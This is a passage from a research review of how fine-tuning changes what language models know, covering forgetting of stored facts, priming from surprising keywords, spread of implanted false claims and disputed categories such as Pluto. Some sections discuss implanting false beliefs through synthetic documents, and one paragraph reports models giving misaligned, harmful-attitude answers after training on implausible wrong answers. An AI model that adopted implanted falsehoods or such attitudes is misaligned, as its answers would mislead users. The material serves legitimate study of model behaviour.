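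Attention is probably not the main cause of the losses when the new facts are entirely unfamiliar. Besides attention layers, a language model has feed-forward layers, which work like a store of facts looked up by subject. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers reproduced the full loss, while training only the attention layers caused almost none. But half of their training examples were well known, and Ghosal and colleagues' reasoning implies that those examples would have kept the model's attention on names.

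### Facts that disappear and come back

*How do language models learn facts?*, which found the early collapse described above, also suggests that the feed-forward layers are responsible. A small model was trained on invented biographies of 64,000 people, then fine-tuned on biographies of new people. Attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a tiny network with no attention layers collapsed in a similar way. Losses were worse when fine-tuning included more new people.

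This collapse did not occur when the model already had weak knowledge of the training facts. In another run, the model began with about 50% accuracy on 120,000 people whom it had rarely seen in pre-training. Fine-tuning on them raised that accuracy to nearly 70% without the rapid loss that new people caused.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a model can partly recover facts it lost during fine-tuning, even if it never sees them again. They pre-trained a model on two sets of biographies, A and B, and fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped only with those in B. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. When the new details overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly from the start.

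A small mathematical model reproduces this sequence. It represents each subject by a vector, called a key:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

All subjects share the vector μ, each subject has its own e, and α sets how much the subjects have in common. The subject-specific parts of different keys are almost perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about α. A training step on a new subject therefore also moves the model's internal representation of every old subject, in the same direction and in proportion to α.

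If the new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, these movements add up, and the model favours that half whatever the question. This hides old facts whose answers are in the other half, although the model's ranking of the answers within that half mostly survives. If the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, the movements largely cancel.

The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each internal representation to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, normalisation shrinks the part of each representation that distinguishes one subject from another. This helps the model with the new subjects at first, because their specific parts still lead to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, it needs those parts again, so training reduces the shift and the model recovers the old facts. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each old fact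 accumulate and cause the slow, lasting decline.

Palit and colleagues eliminated the collapse in a model trained on synthetic biographies by removing the common shift. They also restored old facts in an ordinary pre-trained model by removing one direction from each weight update. A single accuracy score taken early in fine-tuning can therefore greatly overstate how much knowledge the model has permanently lost.

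### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible causes of lasting loss of accuracy. Training might teach a general habit of giving unsupported answers, new facts might use up limited storage, or they might interfere with stored facts about similar subjects. In their experiment with invented city names and random codes, described earlier, training on a million facts about the names lowered accuracy by 39 points, compared with at most 4 for a million facts about the codes. This counts against limited storage, which should have caused damage in both cases.

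They then made two types of names that were partly code. Before fine-tuning, the average similarity between the model's internal representations of the names and those of real cities (1 means identical direction) was 0.45 for pure codes, 0.58 and 0.64 for the partly coded names, and 0.71 for the invented names. After training on 10,000 facts of each type, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, in the same order.

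These experiments don't entirely rule out a habit of guessing. A model could learn to guess only about subjects that resemble the new ones, and random codes resemble very little in the test. But Kaplan and colleagues have other evidence for interference. The model's internal representations of the tested cities moved about twice as far when it learned names as when it learned codes.

They summarise their account in a formula for the probability that a model forgets a stored fact:

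P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

The margin m is the gap in score between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer before fine-tuning. For a one-token answer, this equals the log-odds defined earlier. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact, η is the learning rate, d is the dimension of the representations, and g is a decreasing function. Doubling the number of new facts doubles S and multiplies the denominator by √2, so a stored fact would need a margin about 41% larger to stay equally safe.

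Inserting the measured similarities directly into this formula gives the wrong prediction. S would be at least 10⁶ × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million codes, and at most 10,000 for 10,000 invented names. The codes should then have caused more forgetting than the names, but they caused less. Much of the measured similarity is probably common to all subjects, like μ in the model of Palit and colleagues. The new answers were spread roughly equally across countries, so the movements due to this common part would mostly have cancelled.

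### Remedies for forgetting

Stopping early or filtering out Unknown facts avoids most of the damage, but the model then learns few new facts or none. Replay, which mixes old training text with the new, lets the model keep learning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, replay reduced the final loss and helped restore damaged facts, though it didn't prevent the early collapse. Replay also requires the old data, and people who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have it.

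Kaplan and colleagues had most success with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full set with an additional penalty:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ × divergence from the copy's answer probabilities

The weight λ controls the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the same kind of measure as Du and colleagues' persuasion score. The table compares this method with others in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the best setting found for each penalty and for LoRA.

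| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Shrinking all weights slightly at each step | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Stronger penalty on weights that matter for known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
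| No new facts in the training set | none | 95.8% |

Penalties on the weights don't depend on how much a stored fact overlaps with the new ones, so they don't specifically protect the facts that Kaplan and colleagues consider most at risk. Self-distillation limits changes in the model's answers by training it to match a copy of itself. Matching only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as matching all of them, but matching 76 random tokens gave no protection. The protection therefore comes from preserving the relative probabilities of the most likely answer and its close alternatives.

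Self-distillation had a smaller advantage with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca collection, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below for self-distillation. The test had only 229 questions, so each answer changed accuracy by about 0.4 points.

### Confidence and admitting ignorance

Training on familiar facts protects accuracy but can make a model overconfident. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025; not the team that introduced SDF) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions with six proportions of known and unknown material. To measure how well confidence matched accuracy (calibration), they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between the two across the groups.

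Calibration was worse when the model already knew more of the fine-tuning material. On known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. On unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Confidence kept rising on known questions because the training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and this loss keeps falling as p rises, even after the model answers correctly.

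Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. Wang, Shi and colleagues instead kept the known questions but penalized overconfidence on those the model had already mastered, which reduced the average calibration error in Llama 3 8B by 57% compared with standard fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's ability to decline questions it can't answer. In *Don't Make It Up*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B when a fictional person, Jaime Vasquez, discovered an inclination towards writing. The original model replied that it could find no information about him. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered "16", and a version trained with LoRA answered "1983".

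Their remedy updates only part of the model's weights and adds a penalty during training. They replace the subject of each training example with an invented name and penalise the model if its answer differs from the original model's. This discourages the model from applying what it learned about one person to everyone else. They scored replies by their similarity to standard admissions of ignorance. The practical maximum is about 0.65, and a score below 0.5 usually means that the model didn't admit ignorance. On questions from a second set of invented facts, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.40 and their method scored 0.60. Neither part of the method worked nearly as well alone.

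Both effects make priors harder to measure. A model that has already been fine-tuned may be more confident than its knowledge warrants, or may give definite answers where it lacks knowledge. An experimenter could mistake either for a firmly held belief.

### Are weakly known bystanders lost first?

Two of the studies report accuracy losses separately for each class of bystander. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the loss. The "before" figure is from before fine-tuning for Kaplan and colleagues, and from the best point during training for Gekhman and colleagues. The natural mix contained all four classes in their usual proportions, so just over a third of it was Unknown.

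| Bystander class | Gekhman and colleagues, Unknown facts only | Gekhman and colleagues, natural mix | Kaplan and colleagues, half HighlyKnown and half Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 95.6 → 55.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 93 → 80 |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9 → 36.6 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 64 → 43 |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5 → 12.2 | 14.1 → 14.8 | about 16 → 14 |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on new facts does more damage to less firmly known facts, because accuracy fell 21 points on MaybeKnown facts and 13 on HighlyKnown ones. Their two larger models showed a similar difference. But some of the MaybeKnown loss also occurred in the model trained only on known facts, which ended at about 60% on MaybeKnown facts and 95% on HighlyKnown ones. The model trained on new facts ended 17 and 15 points lower, respectively. Relative to the accuracy of the model trained only on known facts, the loss was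 still larger for MaybeKnown facts, at 28% against 16%.

The order reversed when the training set contained only Unknown facts. HighlyKnown accuracy fell by 40 points and MaybeKnown accuracy by 16, and HighlyKnown facts also lost a larger share of their initial accuracy. In the natural mix, MaybeKnown facts again lost more. Including some known facts in fine-tuning may therefore protect other well-known facts in particular, and which facts outside the training set lose the most accuracy depends on what is in it.

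Training on new facts barely reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts and sometimes raised it. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, however, training only on HighlyKnown facts cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts to 4 or 5%. They suggest that this training strengthens a way of recalling facts that works for well-stored facts but makes weakly stored ones harder to recall.

Accuracy is also an imprecise measure of how much fine-tuning weakens known facts. A HighlyKnown fact can lose most of its margin and still count as correct, while a small loss may be enough to make a MaybeKnown fact count as wrong. Some MaybeKnown answers also change from wrong to right, which offsets part of the drop in accuracy. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues predicts that forgetting becomes less likely as the margin grows, but they compared only the accuracy of whole classes. A direct test would record each bystander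 fact's log-odds before and after fine-tuning, and compare facts with different margins but similar overlap with the new material.

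## How far does an altered fact spread?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's knowledge of other facts, and it can also make the newly trained answer appear in replies to questions the model wasn't trained on. Some of this spread follows reasonably from the new claim, and some has no logical basis. Evidence on the illogical spread suggests that surprising claims spread furthest, which is nearly the opposite of changes to weakly held facts spreading further. Researchers know much less about how the model's prior belief in a fact affects the spread that follows reasonably from the new claim.

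### What ought to change

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's probability that Sydney is the capital of Australia from 0.30 to 0.90. Embassies are usually in capitals, so the model should also become more confident that the United States has its embassy in Sydney. If it gives this a probability of 0.95 when Sydney is the capital and 0.05 when it isn't, then

p(embassy in Sydney) = 0.95 × p(Sydney is the capital) + 0.05 × p(it is not)

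The result rises from 0.32 to 0.86, which is warranted spread. If the model also became more likely to answer "Sydney" when asked where Mozart was born, that would be priming, because Australia's capital is irrelevant to that question.

The warranted rise in the model's belief about the embassy equals the shift in the trained claim multiplied by 0.90, the difference between the two conditional probabilities. If training moves the trained claim from 0.30 to 0.90, the warranted rise is 0.54. If it moves the claim from 0.01 to 0.90, the warranted rise is 0.80. So for the same final level, an ideal reasoner would revise its other beliefs more after giving up a firm belief than after giving up a weak one.

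### How to measure priming

The most detailed study of priming is *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025). It used 1,320 short texts written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, each containing one of twelve keywords. The keywords were three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods, including "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "ramen". Each keyword appeared in 110 texts, which ranged from true statements through exaggerated and false stories to randomly shuffled words.

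The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, mixed in with ordinary instructions or Wikipedia articles. The text replaced one of the eight examples in each training batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They then restored the original model and repeated the procedure with the next text. The models came from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families, and most were small even by 2025 standards.

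One text about hurricanes ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, the model also gave vermilion as a colour for sand, polluted water and human skin.

To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared the keyword's probability before and after training on a set of test prompts about the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

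priming = average over test prompts of [ p_after(keyword | prompt) / p_before(keyword | prompt) ]

A second score measures how well the model learned the text itself:

memorisation = p_after(keyword | preceding text) / p_before(keyword | preceding text)

If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.00001 to 0.002 on the sand prompt and from 0.0001 to 0.01 on the water prompt, the ratios are 200 and 100, and the priming score is 150. The model would still produce "vermilion" no more than 1% of the time, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. But when Sun and colleagues sampled text from the models, they found that the keyword appeared more often as the score rose. It sometimes displaced an answer the model had given with high confidence, such as grey for sand.

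Priming was much weaker, but still present, when the prompts' theme didn't match the keyword, for example when a model trained on a colour keyword answered questions about countries or jobs.

### Surprising words prime more

Sun and colleagues tested which of eight measurements taken before training best predicted the priming score. The measurements included the length and readability of the text, the model's average error on it, and the entropy and probability of the keyword in its original position. The keyword's probability had the strongest and most consistent correlation with priming, and less probable keywords tended to spread more.

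Texts caused priming when their keyword had a probability below about 10⁻³, and very little when it was higher. This was true across the keywords and in all three model families. Training on two texts with different themes at the same time didn't change how much priming each one caused.

The relationship was already clear after three presentations of the text, even when Sun and colleagues showed it to PaLM 2 only once in every 20 batches. When they instead put the text in the prompt, without training on it, the relationship was much weaker, though still visible for some keywords such as "electrician". Testing a text in a prompt therefore doesn't reliably show a developer how much priming it will cause in training.

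Among texts with the same keyword, differences in the priming score can only come from the probabilities after training. The score has a starting probability in its denominator, but all 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities. The memorisation score, however, has the mathematical coupling that complicated the studies of confident beliefs. If training raises every keyword to a probability near 1, the score is roughly one divided by the keyword's starting probability, so surprising keywords automatically score highest.

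*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used five invented facts, including that mammals came from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago. After training on this claim, the model used "79" for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travel and even their DNA content. The researchers also trained the model on a mundane text that used the same keywords sensibly and on a scrambled version of the false text. Both primed the model significantly less than the false text did.

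The mundane version shows that seeing "79" is not enough to cause priming. The scrambled version is harder to explain, because scrambling a sentence should make its words more surprising. Surprise may cause priming only when the text also makes a claim that the model can connect with something it knows. This conclusion is tentative because the published comparison uses only a few test prompts.

### Making the same claim less surprising

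If surprise causes priming, making a keyword more predictable without changing the claim should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this on the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, 48 in all. They had Gemini rewrite each text so that related words led up to the keyword. One original text stated that the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The new version first described the banana as bright red-orange instead of yellow, then named the colour as vermilion.

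The rewriting cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the rewriting changed the keyword's probability without changing the claim.

Some of the drop may come from regression to the mean, since the researchers chose the texts with the highest scores. But two other kinds of rewriting, rephrasing the text and spelling out the consequences of the claim, reduced priming less. Regression alone would reduce priming by about the same amount for each kind of rewriting.

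More seriously, the score tracks only the keyword. The rewritten banana text spreads the surprise over several words, and the model might now produce "red-orange" where it doesn't belong. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related words. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the priming the rewriting removed and how much it shifted to other words.

### Undoing the largest changes

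Sun and colleagues found a second remedy for priming by accident. They compared the model's parameters before and after training, kept only the 15% that had changed most, and reset the rest. The model retained both the text and the priming. When they instead kept the 15% with the next-largest changes, priming fell. This led them to try resetting only the parameters that had changed most.

Resetting the top 4% reduced priming only mildly. Resetting the top 8% cut it by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. The models still largely remembered the text, and resetting didn't make PaLM 2 worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

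There is probably a limit to how much one can reset. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, removing the largest 20% of the changes caused by a false text completely erased the model's memory of it. The paper also describes a remedy that removes the smallest changes instead. During ordinary fine-tuning with an occasional false text mixed in, the researchers discarded the smallest 85% of the accumulated changes every 500 steps. The model learned its main task almost as well but forgot the false text. The false text appeared at most once every 25 steps, so presumably the main task produced most of the large changes and the false text's changes were mostly among the small ones discarded.

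Other ways of limiting spread seem to weaken the implanted belief somewhat. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models trained on synthetic documents about five false claims, including the ones about cakes and Roman concrete. Training biased the models' internal activity toward the implanted subject. Using fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated text, reduced this bias but also affected how much the models' answers agreed with the false claim.

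### Why would surprise cause priming?

Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. One explanation they consider is that learning a surprising word requires a bigger change in its probability, and that this bigger change also affects the model's output on other prompts.

In the simple model of gradient descent described earlier, the total push on the trained answer during training equals the rise in its log-odds. If a test prompt shares parameters with the training text to some fixed degree, the total push on that prompt is proportional to the same rise. Reaching even odds takes a rise of 2.2 from a starting probability of 0.1, 6.9 from 10⁻³ and 11.5 from 10⁻⁵. A word that starts at 10⁻⁵ would therefore prime about five times as strongly, in log-odds, as one that starts at 0.1.

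Kaplan and colleagues explain forgetting in a similar way. In their account, the facts about Bergadena push the model's answer about Milan toward Greece because the model's representations of the two names overlap. Such overlap would explain why altered facts about colours spread mainly to other questions about colours.

The measurements only partly support this explanation. If it were complete, priming would rise together with memorisation in every model. During the first five training steps, it did so in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 also behaved differently from the original, although they share the same architecture. The explanation also predicts a gradual increase in priming, with no threshold at a probability of 10⁻³.

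### Do weakly held facts spread further?

The evidence on priming suggests the opposite. New claims caused the most priming when their keywords had a low probability, meaning that the claims were implausible to the model. When a question has only two possible answers, the new answer is implausible if the old one is firmly held, so overturning a firm belief should cause more priming than overturning a weak one.

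When there are more than two possible answers, a model can give the new one a low probability whether its uncertainty is low or high. It gives "vermilion" a low probability as the colour of a banana because it gives yellow a high one. It might also give "vermilion" a low probability as the colour of joy, but only because many colours would do. Only the banana text contradicts a fact the model has learned. Entropy would be low for the banana and high for joy, but in the tests by Sun and colleagues it predicted priming less well than the keyword's probability did. As with the implanted claims of Slocum and colleagues, the model's uncertainty about the subject matters less than the plausibility of the new answer. But Slocum and colleagues found that plausible claims were easier to implant, whereas Sun and colleagues found that plausible keywords caused less priming.

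Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a similar pattern in behaviour much further from the training data. The wrong answers in their first experiment, described earlier, covered four subjects and five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one might put it afloat in the Gulf of Mexico. After training, they asked the model unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes. In all four subjects, it gave more misaligned answers when the training answers had been less believable to the model. The correlations were above 0.8 on one set of questions and above 0.7 on another. When the wrong answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme.

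How the training text presents a claim also affects this kind of spread. For 11 of the 12 single facts they implanted, training on answers from a coherent false world caused less misalignment than training on answers from a model told to assert the falsehood. Implausible claims may therefore cause the most misalignment when the model learns to state them without coming to believe them. Sun and colleagues didn't measure belief, so it isn't clear whether priming works the same way.

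### When do models draw the right conclusions?

Results vary widely on whether an altered fact spreads to the beliefs that should change with it. Slocum and colleagues' models used implanted claims in practical tasks and rough estimates, while Hase and colleagues' small model almost never updated facts that depended on the one it had learned. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, the larger of two Llama models kept unrelated beliefs stable but didn't always update related ones.

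One reason for the variation may be that models learn warranted and unwarranted connections in the same way. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught five models facts about invented people. In one version, people spoke the language of the city they lived in, such as French in Paris. In others the link was arbitrary. For example, everyone who lived in a certain country wrote code in Java. The training data stated both facts for a fifth of the people and only where they lived for the rest. The researchers then tested whether the models inferred the missing fact.

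The models extended new facts along both real and arbitrary links, even with only four complete examples of each pairing. The researchers ranked all the candidate answers by probability and scored each model by the average rank of the expected answer, with zero as the top. Scores were between 0.00 and 0.13 for real cities and languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for the arbitrary links and for a version that paired cities with the wrong languages. With ten candidates, a random order would average 4.5, so one model apparently learned nothing from one of the false pairings. All five models did best on the real pairing. Prior knowledge therefore seems to help a new fact spread along connections the model has already learned.

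Huang and colleagues trace this behaviour to gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions. In a one-layer network, learning a single rule that links Paris with French is simpler than storing each person's language separately. The network then applies that rule to new people, whether or not the link makes sense.

How far an altered fact spreads also depends on how the model stores its existing knowledge. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They trained a model to associate Paris with "crab", presenting this as a detail from a novel, and tested whether it would also answer "crab" for Munich. The training never mentioned continents, so the model had to use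 what it already knew about them.

Before training, they also fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity as it read each name, and measured how accurately the classifier identified the continent. Across 70 relations, this accuracy correlated with success on new names at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The model's accuracy at stating the original facts correlated less strongly with that success, at 0.63 to 0.74, or 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the classifier's accuracy. The models' mistakes also tended to match the classifier's predictions. When a model wrongly answered "zebra" for Munich, the classifier had often placed Munich in Asia.

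New facts spread further when they built on relations that the model knew well and stored in an accessible form, so these results don't support the idea that weak knowledge helps a change spread. But the experiment measured how well the model knew those relations, and it didn't overwrite any existing fact. No study in this area has overwritten facts with different priors to the same final level of belief and compared how many of their consequences changed.

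### Distance from the trained claim

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that changes in political opinions fade as questions become less related to the training data. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations changed most on direct political questions and less on broader questions about worldview, but they also behaved differently on a practical test of gender bias. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed the models' attitudes only on directly related questions, not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks.

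That seems to conflict with the results from the cake-baking models, which used the wrong oven temperature when writing code. The tasks may explain the difference. Code for an oven has to include a temperature, but a model that disapproves of factory farming can do most tasks without acting on that view.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) found that opinions spread further still. After GPT-4.1 was trained on defensible answers about economics with a left-wing or right-wing slant, its answers about criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste shifted in the same political direction. Putting a few of the same examples in a prompt showed which way the answers would shift, but fine-tuning made them more extreme. Prompting may therefore predict the direction of the spread better than its size.

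Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of how far an altered fact spreads, in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They built a network of about 430,000 facts from Wikidata, linking facts that mention the same person, place or thing. They then taught models false versions of some facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and retested questions about nearby facts that the models had previously answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of these questions that Qwen3.5-9B then got wrong. In three of the four conditions, a penalty during training discouraged the model from changing its answers about a small set of other facts.

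| Facts protected during training | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 74.6 |
| Random facts | 82.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.9 |
| Facts with rare answers | 92.5 | 72.1 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.2 |
| Facts with popular answers | 81.1 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 63.4 | 63.9 |

The error rate falls only slowly with distance, and it seems too high for the errors to have spread from fact to fact. In a separate test with 100 updates at once, the same model lost 89.9% of its correct answers to questions that shared no people, places or things with the updates. Training probably damaged the model's recall more generally or changed how it worded its answers, which could produce errors because the scoring accepted only exact matches and known aliases. The measure also counts any new error, whether or not it contains the newly trained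 answer, so it combines priming with ordinary forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that facts with popular answers were more likely to become wrong in all four models tested. They define an answer's popularity as the number of facts in the network that share it. Changing facts with popular answers also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, though this was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. Similar spelling explained little of the damage, because nearly identical names had an error rate of 64% but made up less than 1% of the pairs. This doesn't contradict the work on Bergadena, which measured overlap inside the model, where two names can be close without sharing many letters.

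This is weak evidence that firmly held facts are fragile and spread errors widely, because a model can give a popular answer without being confident in it. A model that knows nothing about a company can often name its country correctly by guessing "United States". Some of the popular facts may therefore have been lucky guesses, which would be easy to disturb. Zhang and colleagues required only that the model's first answer be correct, and didn't compare facts by the probability the model gave them.

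## Are facts about disputed categories easier to change?

A category is disputed when informed sources disagree about what belongs in it, or when its boundary is vague. Facts about such categories, such as whether Pluto is a planet, may be easier to change because the model's training data already includes many texts that support the other answer. No published experiment appears to have tested this by fine-tuning models on claims that have the same prior but differ in how disputed they are. The nearest evidence suggests that a rival answer is easier to implant when the model already treats it as plausible, but doesn't show whether the dispute has any further effect.

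### How categories come to be disputed

Whether Pluto is a planet depends on the definition. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. Some planetary scientists would instead count any object that is massive enough for gravity to make it round but too light for nuclear fusion. That definition would give the solar system more than 100 planets, including Pluto and our Moon (Pearson, 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*).

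The tomato is a similar case. Botanists call it a fruit because it grows from a flower and contains seeds, while cooks treat it as a vegetable. They agree about the tomato's properties and differ only in how they use the words.

Other categories have no sharp boundary under any definition. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) describes a classic experiment in which people named drawings of containers. They agreed about typical cups and bowls but not about shapes in between. In another experiment, people judged whether items belonged to categories such as fruit. When they repeated the task a few weeks later, they often changed their answers on borderline items.

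Sources can also change over time. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) recounts that textbooks listed nine planets for decades after Pluto's discovery in 1930. A model's training data includes text from before and after the IAU's vote. Asteroids lost their planet status more gradually. According to *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets* (2018), scientists accepted hundreds of asteroids as planets, and it was only around the 1950s that theorists stopped calling all but the largest ones planets.

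These causes can occur together. The IAU's definition of a planet competes with another definition, replaced an older usage, and ends with a vague condition that a planet must have cleared its orbit. A planetary scientist quoted by National Geographic argues that Earth and Jupiter don't meet this condition because asteroids still share their orbits.

### What a dispute does to a model's answers

When definitions compete, a model's answer should depend on which definition the question brings to mind. If w is the weight the model gives to the botanical sense of "fruit", then

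p(fruit) = w × p(fruit | botany) + (1 − w) × p(fruit | cooking)

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.98 to a tomato being a fruit in a question about botany and 0.05 in a question about cooking. If it weights the two senses of "fruit" equally when a question doesn't specify one, the probability is 0.515 and the entropy is almost exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. When the question does specify the sense, the average entropy is only 0.21 bits. Most of the entropy in the first case therefore comes from the ambiguity of the question rather than uncertainty about the answer in either sense.

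A model's answers about whether a container halfway between a cup and a bowl is a cup could also have an entropy of 1 bit, but naming a definition wouldn't reduce it much. The answers might still vary with the wording, but in no consistent direction. If the sources changed over time, the date in the question should affect the answer most. The model should tend to answer nine when asked how many planets a 1995 textbook lists and eight when asked how many the solar system has today, but it could give either answer if the question has no date.

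The language of a question can also be a cue. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) measures whether models give different answers about the same disputed territory when asked in different languages. An experimenter who asked only in English could mistake a belief that depends on language for a firm one.

Under the formula, fine-tuning could also seem to reverse a belief about tomatoes without changing what the model knows about them. If training on recipes lowered w from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability of answering "fruit" to the bare question would fall from 0.515 to 0.143, while the answers to questions that name botany or cooking would stay the same. To detect this, an experimenter would have to ask both kinds of question before and after training.

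Models can also learn that a dispute exists. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) quotes a Llama 2 answer that gives the IAU's definition, concludes that Pluto is no longer a planet, and adds that many people still consider it one. The answer also includes the false claim that Pluto is too small to be spherical. A model can therefore give the official verdict for partly false reasons, so the verdict alone doesn't show how well it understands the dispute.

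### Would a dispute make a fact easier to change?

Facts about disputed categories might be easier to change because the language model already gives some probability to a rival answer. Both the simple model of gradient descent and the results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that such an answer needs less training to replace the original one.

But this argument is about plausibility, so it applies equally to an undisputed claim with the same prior. The dispute itself would matter only if it came with some further advantage. For example, the model may have already learned the rival answer's implications. A model trained on many old textbooks has learned how people write about nine planets, so fine-tuning might only need to make it use that knowledge by default.

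Facts about disputed categories may instead be harder to change, because a model may have seen a lot of evidence on both sides. An ideal reasoner with that much evidence would be hard to move, as in the earlier Beta example. A model may also have learned to answer that it depends on the definition. Training would then have to displace this third, well-supported answer as well as the official one.

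Both arguments depend on the rival answer keeping its support during pre-training. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* tests something close to this in small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the probability a model gave the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%.

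In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share of the probability was 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when one consistent false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. A rival definition of "planet" is more like a consistent rule than a set of random mistakes, so its probability might stay high in a similar way. But this may not hold for every consistent rule, since the correct solution's share was 56% against a different one. The experiment also covered only pre-training, so it doesn't show how hard the resulting balance is to change.

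The opposing argument also assumes that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the amount of earlier evidence as well as on the current probability, but the experiments described so far give little sign that it does.

### Which beliefs give way when the prompt changes?

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) looked for beliefs that models abandon easily. They tested 21 open models on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Each model classified a statement as true, false or neither, then classified it again after a prompt containing 100 other statements that were neither true nor false in the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as statements about the location of Bikini Bottom, and others used newly invented names, such as the city of Norminsk.

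The invented names changed the models' beliefs more. For cities, the typical model stopped accepting just over half of the true statements it had accepted before, compared with 17 to 27% after the statements from fiction. These figures count changes to "neither" as well as to "false", so they include cases in which a model only became more cautious.

The researchers then grouped the withdrawn statements by their internal representations and had Claude Sonnet 4 compare them with nearby statements the models had kept. The table shows the themes that emerged after a manual review.

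| Theme | Example | Models showing it (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or obscure concepts | nard | 15 |
| Borderline relationships | A violin is a string | 12 |
| Technical terms | pseudomonas as a bacterial genus | 12 |
| Names with several meanings | Lima, which is also a city in Ohio | 10 |
| Medical claims that need qualification | morphine for colic | 10 |
| Political ambiguity | Dededo Village in Guam | 6 |

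Borderline relationships and political ambiguity are the themes closest to disputed categories, but rare concepts appeared in more models than either. Some of the borderline examples may also be unstable because they are poorly worded. A violin is a string instrument, so uncertainty about the statement that it is a string is reasonable. The counts show how many models had each theme, not how much more often they withdrew statements of that kind, so they can't show that ambiguity makes a belief less stable.

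This experiment changed only the prompt. In a parallel test, Dies and colleagues kept the models fixed and retrained a truth probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. In every domain, fewer than 8% of the true statements lost their "true" classification after the retraining. They suggest studying disputed claims in future work.

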